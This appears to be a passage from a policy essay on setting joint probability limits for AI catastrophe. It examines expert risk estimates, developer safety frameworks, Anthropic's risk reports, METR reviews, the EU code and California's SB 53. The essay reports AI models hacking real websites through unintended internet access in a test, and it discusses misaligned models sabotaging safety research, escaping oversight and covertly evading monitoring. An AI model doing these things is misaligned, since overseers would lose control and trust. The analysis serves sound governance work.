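The study's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Co-author Neil Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. However, limits in those industries usually apply to one reactor or one type of aircraft, while each of the panel's figures covers all the AI in the world. If 400 reactors each just met the NRC's limit on core damage, and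 accidents were independent, the chance of at least one core-damage accident somewhere within five years would be about 18%. Most such accidents would kill far fewer than a million people, so the panel's figures are still alarming, but the gap between AI risk and nuclear limits is smaller than a comparison with a single reactor suggests.

### One attack in several domains

If terrorists used an AI model to design a virus that killed two million people, the attack would fall under two categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to cause mass harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers models able to help with weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the model's own goals. Adding the two categories' estimates, 21.0% and 21.5%, would count this attack twice.

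Saeri and colleagues explain in the study's supplement that they chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant the categories to be mutually exclusive. In the main text, they acknowledge that these two categories overlap in practice, and that AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The taxonomy's designers had assigned each risk they found in the literature to the single most relevant category, but a real attack could still fit several.

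Some of the domains cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". The model in the example might have reached the terrorists because its developer rushed the release to beat a rival, no regulator had the power to stop the release, and nobody understood the model well enough to notice what it could do. The same two million deaths would then also count under competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency, making five domains.

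The experts differed in how they counted harms that overlap with other domains. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, against a panel average of 14%, reasoning that it directly causes other harms. Another thought that lack of transparency had no serious consequences of its own and that other domains captured its effects better, but still gave it a low, nonzero chance of harm. Averaging such answers mixes estimates of the harm a condition contributes to with estimates of only the harm not counted under other domains.

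A joint limit needs a list of outcomes, with conditions such as racing and weak oversight included in the estimate for each outcome. Any such list is still partly a matter of taste. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reviewed earlier groupings of catastrophic AI risks, many with between two and six categories, and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective". Chin's own analysis uses six, including separate entries for sudden and gradual loss of control. Splitting a 1% limit equally among six categories would allow each about 0.17%, four times the share under the 24-domain list.

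### What counts as a catastrophe

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. One panellist objected that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the result would count as a catastrophe even in an otherwise flourishing society. Another wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of "$20b per year", apparently spreading the $100 billion over five years. On that reading, catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain, but other experts may have imagined a single disaster.

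Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one type of harm, and that the thresholds for different types may not be equally severe. Permanent authoritarian rule, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that small changes to the definitions could move a domain across the 10% line.

Whether AI meets a limit can depend on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments counted only events that kill at least about 800 million people. AI would meet a 1% joint limit on that outcome under the tournaments' estimates, but the panel's estimates put the risk of the milder outcome at many times 1%.

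### Who answered, and compared with what

Saeri and colleagues chose the panellists for their expertise in AI risk, not for their forecasting accuracy, because general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical domains apart. They also cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and they may worry most about the domains they chose to rate. Only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers could track through invitations and nominations completed the survey. The answers date from autumn 2025, and AI has changed a good deal since.

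These problems probably push the estimates up, but they seem unlikely to explain a factor of 240. Even if every estimate were ten times too high, the corrected figure for dangerous capabilities would still be about 2%, twice a total limit of 1%.

Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asking how much the figures would change if the questions covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed, without adding to them. The panel's comments give this some support. One expert described the environmental risk as already severe without AI, and another asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI. A limit on the risk that AI adds would need estimates for worlds with and without AI, but both of the study's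 scenarios include AI.

### Asking for the parts and the whole

Overlap makes a sum too large even when each estimate is right. Separate questions can also change the estimates themselves. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994 that people judge descriptions of events, and that a description feels more likely when it names more of the ways the event could happen. In their *support theory*, each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as against an alternative B is

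s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

According to the theory, if someone splits A into separate parts A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). The parts together tend to seem more likely than the whole. This is called the unpacking effect.

In one of their experiments, participants put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which adds up to 73%. These categories do not overlap, so the two answers should have matched. The true share is above 90%, so the sum was closer. For unnatural causes, the true share is below 10%, but participants gave 32% for the whole category and a total of 53% for its parts. Unpacking a category into parts can remind people of causes they forgot or make an overestimate worse, and the gap between the two answers does not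 show which happened.

The panel saw 24 named domains, most with definitions that listed several ways to cause harm. Unpacking the risks into specific parts like this could well have raised the panel's estimates. Nobody can measure the effect, because the experts gave no estimate of the total risk to compare with the parts. Most earlier surveys asked only about AI as a whole, and Saeri and colleagues found few that compared different AI risks systematically.

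The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, asked the same people to estimate a total risk and its parts, but it treated AI as a single part. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes, 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. Those parts add up to less than half the total, which shows that asking about causes separately need not produce an inflated sum. This does not refute support theory, because medians need not add up and the total also covers other causes.

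A future panel could test for unpacking by asking a random half of its members only for the total. The other half could give a total first and then estimate what share of those catastrophes would involve each domain. If an expert gives a total of 20%, with weapons involved in half of the catastrophes and competitive dynamics in four fifths, the domain figures are 10% and 16%. These figures overlap because some catastrophes involve both domains, but the regulator already has the total and doesn't need to add them.

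## How AI developers set separate thresholds for each danger

The leading AI developers' safety frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. The developers do not use probabilities of catastrophe, like those the expert panel estimated, as limits.

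A capability threshold is a proxy for a level of risk, much as the NRC's limit on large early releases is a proxy for its goal on prompt deaths. But AI developers have not stated a comparable goal, so nobody can work out how much risk they accept from a model just below every threshold.

### Five frameworks without a total

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for Claude models in four domains. OpenAI has a *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind a *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta a *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI a *Risk Management Framework*. Such policies began as voluntary commitments and now also help developers meet legal duties in the EU and some US states. Developers revise them often (Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026), so the table gives the date of each version.

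| Developer | Version | Domains | What a threshold describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | An ability, or a way of using AI, that calls for a strong argument that the model is safe |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | "High" if a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, "Critical" if it could open new ones |
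| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | An ability that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards |
| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | How far a model would help someone carry out a listed catastrophic scenario |
| xAI | August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | How often a model gives forbidden or dishonest answers in tests |

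None of these versions states a maximum probability of catastrophe, either for any single domain or for all domains together. Anthropic, for example, wants developers of sufficiently capable models to argue that small groups will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A reader cannot tell whether a rise from 1% to 1.2% would count as significant.

Some of the thresholds contain numbers, but the numbers measure ability. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and the trend pointed to further acceleration. If better hardware and methods would normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, doubling the pace would make it 81 times as effective, because two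 years of progress would fit into one. The threshold is demanding and fairly precise, but it does not specify how likely a catastrophe would be once a model crossed it.

The lists of domains also differ. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. OpenAI does have such a threshold. In August 2026 it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If each company published a total for its own list, the totals would cover different sets of hazards.

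### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

Of these frameworks, xAI's comes closest to setting a numerical risk limit. Its August 2025 version requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for dangerous help such as instructions for making weapons. For loss of control, it requires that a model be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test.

A limit of this kind is easy to check. If about 60 independent queries all go unanswered, that shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. An outsider with a suitable set of queries could repeat the test, which is an advantage over a threshold that depends on the developer's judgement.

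The answer rate doesn't determine the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many times an attacker can ask. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five different restricted questions, and the model answers 5% of attempts, independently. At that rate, an attacker who asks each question once has about a 1 in 3.2 million chance of getting all five answers. An attacker who can try up to 40 phrasings of each question has about a 50% chance.

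The result also depends on the mix of questions. If a test has 900 questions that the model always refuses and 100 on which it fails 49 times, the overall failure rate is 4.9% and the model passes. An attacker whose questions resemble the difficult 100 would get an answer about half the time. A developer could lower the measured rate by adding easy questions, without making the model safer.

Turning an answer rate into a probability of catastrophe requires knowing how many people will attempt an attack, how persistent they will be, how much the answers help and how often an attack succeeds. The rate can overstate the danger as well as understate it, because some answers will be wrong or no better than what a library offers. It is best treated as one input to a risk assessment, the failure rate of a single safeguard, like the failure rate of a reactor's pumps.

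### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries, grouped under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

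One of the most widespread gaps was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, a limit on how likely a given harm may be before the company must act. The other gaps the researchers considered most serious were the lack of thresholds for pausing development and the lack of systematic ways to look for unknown risks.

These scores measure how closely written policies match a checklist, so they do not show which company's models are safest. A company could also gain credit for a numerical tolerance that nobody can check. The study predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, but the July 2026 version still has no numerical tolerance, and that is the most important gap for a joint limit.

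### Why developers separate the dangers

Developers set separate thresholds partly because different threats need different safeguards. To keep novices from making weapons, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous answers, and pays outsiders to find ways around them. Well-funded groups might steal the model, so for novel weapons the company recommends much stronger security. Neither measure offers much protection against a misaligned model working inside the company, which calls for close monitoring, human review of its code and limits on what it can reach. For automated research, Anthropic thinks the safeguards should restrain even the developer's chief executive.

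This is a good argument for separate safeguards and estimates, but the risks can still be added up. Launch companies need different precautions against falling debris and toxic gas, yet the FAA adds the two risks together.

Lack of knowledge is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. Its policies have become less specific as it has gained experience. The first, from 2023, included a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. Anthropic removed the buffer in 2024 because testing was not mature enough to establish how large it should be. In 2026 it also stopped listing the exact controls future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid. It now asks for a strong argument instead, and admits that developers may disagree about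 what counts as one. It says that outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

Flexible thresholds are easier to change when they become inconvenient. Anthropic revised its definition for automated research in April and July 2026, and its definition for novel weapons in May. It says the April revision mostly clarified its original meaning, and the July one dealt with cases the old wording handled badly. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless, and to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. That would often produce sensible decisions, but outsiders could not use the threshold to predict how much risk a company will accept.

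Anthropic has some rough figures. Its *Risk Report* for February 2026 explains that the company sometimes estimates a threat's expected damages when deciding whether to prioritize it. At other times, it reasons informally about which threats combine high likelihood with high damage. Such estimates may be too weak to serve as limits, but they could still show which hazards contribute most to the total, which is how the NRC wants operators to use uncertain estimates.

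### Four ratings in February 2026

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's activities as a whole, including some models it uses only internally. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the main ratings in the February report are in words rather than numbers.

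| Category | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside powerful organisations | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research in key domains | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

The policy also requires an overall assessment. In the February report's assessment, Anthropic wrote that risks were low "for each of our priority threat models". It added that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because the company could do useful things by staying at the forefront of AI.

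Four risks that are each low can add up to a total risk that is not. Suppose, for illustration, that "low" means at most 1% and "very low" means at most 0.1%. With one "low" risk and three "very low" ones, the union bound puts the chance of at least one catastrophe at no more than 1.3%, which is above the ceiling for "low". If "very low" can mean up to 0.5%, the bound rises to 2.5%. The report does not give either word a numerical range, so readers cannot do this calculation with the real ratings. They can conclude only that the total risk is at least as large as the largest of the four.

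The categories also overlap. Anthropic is most concerned about sabotage that would raise the likelihood of some other global catastrophe by half or more. If sabotage raised the chance of a catastrophe from automated research from 1% to 1.5%, the extra half a percentage point should be counted once, under either sabotage or automated research. The people rating each category would have to agree beforehand where to count it. Otherwise they might both include it and overstate the total, or each leave it to the other and understate the total.

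Anthropic named a further risk, not included in the four ratings, that its work on powerful models may help other developers build them sooner. Competitors may copy its models' abilities by training on the models' answers, learn from leaked or published methods, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Those competitors may have weaker safeguards, and faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation.

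Anthropic also sees possible benefits in faster AI development. It might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or produce advanced AI before computing power is plentiful enough to make progress even more abrupt. The company could not say whether the overall effect was good or bad, and called these factors "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions about low risk. For a joint limit, acceleration would be a common cause of every listed hazard, mostly through models that Anthropic does not control.

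### A rating that lacked support

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the automated research section of an Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that its best model was far from automating research completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that this argument overlooks what could happen before full automation. A model that does half of a research team's work may speed up progress considerably, even if it could never replace the team.

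METR had access to nonpublic evidence, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated in anticipation of Anthropic's changes to the text, and advised readers to use the original.

An unsupported rating makes any total that includes it less reliable, though it does not mean that the risk is high. In the illustration above, if the evidence on automated research supported only "low" and not "very low", its entry would rise from 0.1% to 1% and the bound from 1.3% to 2.2%, however carefully the other three categories had been assessed.

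Ratings also assume that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure in August that filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 report had listed such filters among the main protections behind its rating for known weapons. The effect on risk depends on who the contractors were and what they asked, but an estimate based on the filters' test results would have missed the gap.

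### One company's risk and the industry's

Anthropic assesses two kinds of risk in each category. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

Each company's marginal risk can be much lower than the industry's total risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a terrorist group will carry out a catastrophic attack with AI help, and that any one of five companies' models would be good enough. If one company withdrew its model, the group would use another, so each company's marginal risk is zero. Yet the five models together create a 5% risk. The union bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the probabilities of events, and a marginal risk is the difference between two probabilities. Every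 company could therefore comply with a regulator's cap on marginal risk while the industry's total risk stayed at 5%.

Absolute risk, as Anthropic defines it, would reveal the problem. In this example it is 5% for every company, because an industry of similar models would still give the group what it needs. But that industry is hypothetical, and if Anthropic's safeguards are better than its competitors', the actual risk may be higher than Anthropic's estimate.

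Before 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic changed this because it feared that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. Its policy now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic has also promised to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

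The reasoning is sound for a single company, but every company can use it. All five developers in the example could correctly say that stopping would achieve nothing, and the attack would remain just as likely. Anthropic's policy provides some protection against relying on this argument too easily. If the company considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the Risk Report.

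### From "very low" to "low"

Misalignment became a greater concern during 2026. A model is misaligned, roughly, if something in its workings leads it towards behaviour that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated this risk as very low for its new Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the risk rating in the summary of its document on two later models from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Axios reported that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

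Neither term has a stated range, so readers could not tell how much the risk had grown in April while the label stayed the same, how large the June error was, or whether the August change was a small step across a boundary or a large increase. With even a rough numerical range for each rating, they could have compared the four documents.

Anthropic also became less sure of its judgement. In August it said its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models' abilities. This affected its assessment of Model 2, which it uses internally and does not plan to release.

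### An exact sum with unknown parts

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August examines misalignment much more formally. It defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that safeguards fail to prevent, and divides it into three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered).

The covered part is harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through one of eight listed pathways. These pathways broadly involve interfering with safety research, planting weaknesses for later models to use, escaping oversight, and interfering with other AI companies or governments. The uncovered part is harm from natural misalignment by any other route. The engineered part is harm from misalignment that a person or another AI system created on purpose.

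The sum is exact because the definitions place each case of misalignment in only one part, and expected harms add up even if the parts are dependent. If a catastrophe needed both a natural and an engineered flaw, analysts would have to choose which part to count it in, but they could still count it once. The total also covers routes to harm that nobody has listed, which the four ratings in February did not. Similarly, a regulator can reserve part of a joint limit for unlisted hazards.

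Anthropic then divides the covered part again. Some misalignment is already known. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across a wide range of situations, or may appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the expected harm is a product:

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm not prevented.

For example, a 2% chance of misalignment that would kill a million people, with safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm, gives 0.02 × 1,000,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 expected deaths.

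Mowshowitz calls these steps accounting identities. They are true by definition, but he doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in them. Anthropic describes these quantities in words, which cannot be multiplied or added. It considers the harm from known misalignment low and unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, and it thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if pervasive misalignment does exist.

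Even with numbers, the product would be easy to get wrong, because the last factor has to reflect how well the safeguards work when the model is misaligned. Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic's claim about unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model is badly misaligned in a wide range of situations and nobody has noticed, the company's monitoring has already failed and is unlikely to prevent the harm. In the example, safeguards that prevented only 20% of the harm in such a case would leave 16,000 expected deaths, eight times as many.

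The fraction must also reflect how much harm the safeguards prevent, not how often they work. Suppose half of all incidents would kill a thousand people each and the other half would kill a million each. Safeguards that stop all of the smaller incidents and none of the larger ones work half the time but prevent only about 0.1% of the deaths.

### One assumption behind many claims

Much of the August argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving evidence. The absence of warning signs is good evidence against serious misalignment if the models lack this ability, but weak evidence if they have it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would also fail if the models had this ability.

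One mistake could undermine all of the claims about pervasive misalignment, context-dependent misalignment and safeguards, much as the five hazards in the earlier example all depended on one monitoring system. Someone who treated these claims as independent reasons for confidence would be too confident.

Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would reliably notice warning signs. He points to a test in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. This is evidence against assuming that the company would quickly notice visible misbehaviour, though it does not show that the models were hiding anything.

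Anthropic uses a different kind of argument for dangers outside the eight pathways. It claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so little expected harm lies there. Mowshowitz objects that the company chose the eight pathways and then prepared an answer to each, so its success with them is weak evidence that it can handle a danger it did not foresee. Some of Anthropic's safeguards may still help against unforeseen dangers, as a reactor's containment building does. For instance, restricting what a model can access limits the damage from several kinds of misbehaviour, including some that nobody has listed.

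Anthropic's argument implies that the covered risk is very low, but the company chose "low" to allow for greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that it had little choice, because it had already rated the engineered part "low". A sum of expected harms cannot be smaller than its largest part, so the total could not be "very low". Little else can be concluded from the ratings without numbers. Anthropic formally summed the risks only for misalignment, and did not combine the result with its ratings for automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

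### Who checks the ratings

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models that cross the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one but had not done so for the August report.

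METR did review the August section on misalignment, but with less information than it had for its earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or block its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. They expect different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access.

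## What the EU code of practice and US state laws require

Many AI companies wrote their safety frameworks to keep a promise they made in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

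The commitments are voluntary and let a company define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, its safeguards or how people will use the model, as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed them. A joint limit, such as a 1% chance of any listed catastrophe, would have qualified, but none of the five frameworks described earlier has one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that companies' risk estimates are mostly qualitative and that the few numerical ones often come from consulting experts.

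In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds and aimed to have proposals ready for a summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But in June 2025, after that summit, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts convened by the University of Oxford, that companies were still being left to choose acceptable levels of risk.

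Separate thresholds can also let total risk rise over time. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep" when companies measure each model's added risk against whatever is already on the market. If each new model is allowed to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, ten models can add two points without any crossing a threshold.

### The EU code's test for overall risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are roughly large-scale risks specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply, although following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological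 and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

Measure 4.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the acceptance rules. For each of the four risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may also include risk estimates in the definition. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

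These limits apply to each hazard separately, but the company must also determine whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and justify how its tiers or other criteria ensure that it is. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

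This requirement covers the risks jointly but sets no numerical limit. The chapter does not define "overall systemic risk" or require an estimate of it. It does require an estimate of each risk's probability and severity, but a single word such as "moderate" is enough. Four "moderate" ratings cannot be added into an overall estimate, and neither can Anthropic's "low" and "very low" ratings.

The company also chooses the criteria. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies decide how much risk they will tolerate, but argues that having to define that level in advance stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This protection is only partial, because a signatory may update its framework if it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

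When signatories apply their criteria, they must leave a safety margin that allows for errors in testing, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. These are all reasons the estimate for one risk may be too low. The margin does not correct for the number of risks, so a company with ten well-measured risks could use the same margins as a company with two.

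The overall risk covers only one model. The chapter counts different versions of a model together, so a company cannot split the risk among them, but it does not add up the risks of different models or companies. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules. If 15 companies each had one model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14%.

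### How the Oxford group would build risk tiers

The Oxford group uses "risk tier" for a band of expected harm with safeguards fixed in advance. Caputo and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If a company judged each harm separately by this standard, it would accept six serious harms at 1% each, even though the chance of at least one occurring could exceed 5%.

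The group would base tiers on numerical estimates wherever possible. Cyberattacks are a promising case because years of incident reports provide a baseline. Attackers will also probably use AI to break into weak systems before hardened ones, so small harms should give some warning of larger ones. Where numerical estimates are not possible, the group would write representative scenarios. A scenario that came true in full would mark the highest tier, and partial versions would mark lower ones. The group would define tiers by capabilities only where scenarios did not work either. The EU code has the opposite priorities, since its tiers must refer to capabilities but need not refer to risk estimates.

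Near a boundary, a measurement error could put a model in too low a tier, so the group wants safety buffers that match the likely error and are larger in the higher tiers. This is sensible but hard to do when nobody knows the size of the error, as Anthropic found with its own buffer.

Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to match safeguards to tiers. In the first, evaluators estimate a system's overall risk as the probability of a given harm, and the company chooses safeguards until that risk is low enough. They give the hypothetical example of a safeguard that reduces successful misuse by 10% and costs $500,000. Suppose a system has a 1.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the limit is 1%, and risk falls in proportion to misuse. One such safeguard lowers the risk to 1.08%, which is still above the limit. Two that work independently lower it to 0.97%, for $1 million. The company can look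 for a cheaper option, and an outside auditor could check the result. If the estimate covers all the system's hazards, this method is a risk budget under a joint limit.

In the second approach, a regulator requires particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. The group thinks this may be better while knowledge of safeguards is limited, or if regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. One of its examples is protection against model theft. Several hazards share theft as a cause, so a company that considered each hazard separately might undervalue that protection.

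### Enforcement of the EU rules so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

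Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit.

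The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the rules on who within a company oversees, manages and checks systemic risk. This guidance could help companies assess their total risk, because teams that each handle one hazard have no reason to add up their results unless someone is responsible for the total. But the guidance is about how responsibilities are divided, and Measure 4.1 does not specify how the responsible person should judge the overall risk.

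Companies' freedom to choose their own methods makes the results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats even for biological risk alone. Martino Lena objects more broadly that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that partly come from the companies. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing. Companies would still make those choices, but if the classification included the test for overall risk, outsiders could at least see whether a company had one.

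### California's single definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, starts from a definition of the harm. The California State Assembly's committee analysis of the bill describes a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model doing something on a short list:

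- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal government activity, as Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) notes. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

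Some summaries blur the structure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the deaths and damage alongside the three kinds of behaviour, as if help with a weapon were a catastrophic risk whatever the harm. In the Assembly's version, the three behaviours are different routes to one harm. If H is an incident of the required size, and W, C and E are the three routes, the event is

H and (W or C or E).

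A joint limit would cap the probability of almost exactly this event, and listing weapons in more detail would not change the event. But the definition sets no maximum probability, ε. Its only language about likelihood is "foreseeable and material." The law requires developers to address a risk that meets that description, but not to keep it below a stated level.

The definition also excludes harm that is large only when added up across incidents. Ten separate attacks that each injured 40 people would cause 400 casualties, but none would be large enough to count. A limit on expected harm would include the harm from all ten.

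California's two severity thresholds are also far lower than the expert panel's. Its casualty threshold, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths, is about 20,000 times lower than the panel's million deaths, while its damage threshold is only 100 times lower than the panel's $100 billion. A probability limit chosen for one definition could therefore be unsuitable for the other.

### New York and Illinois

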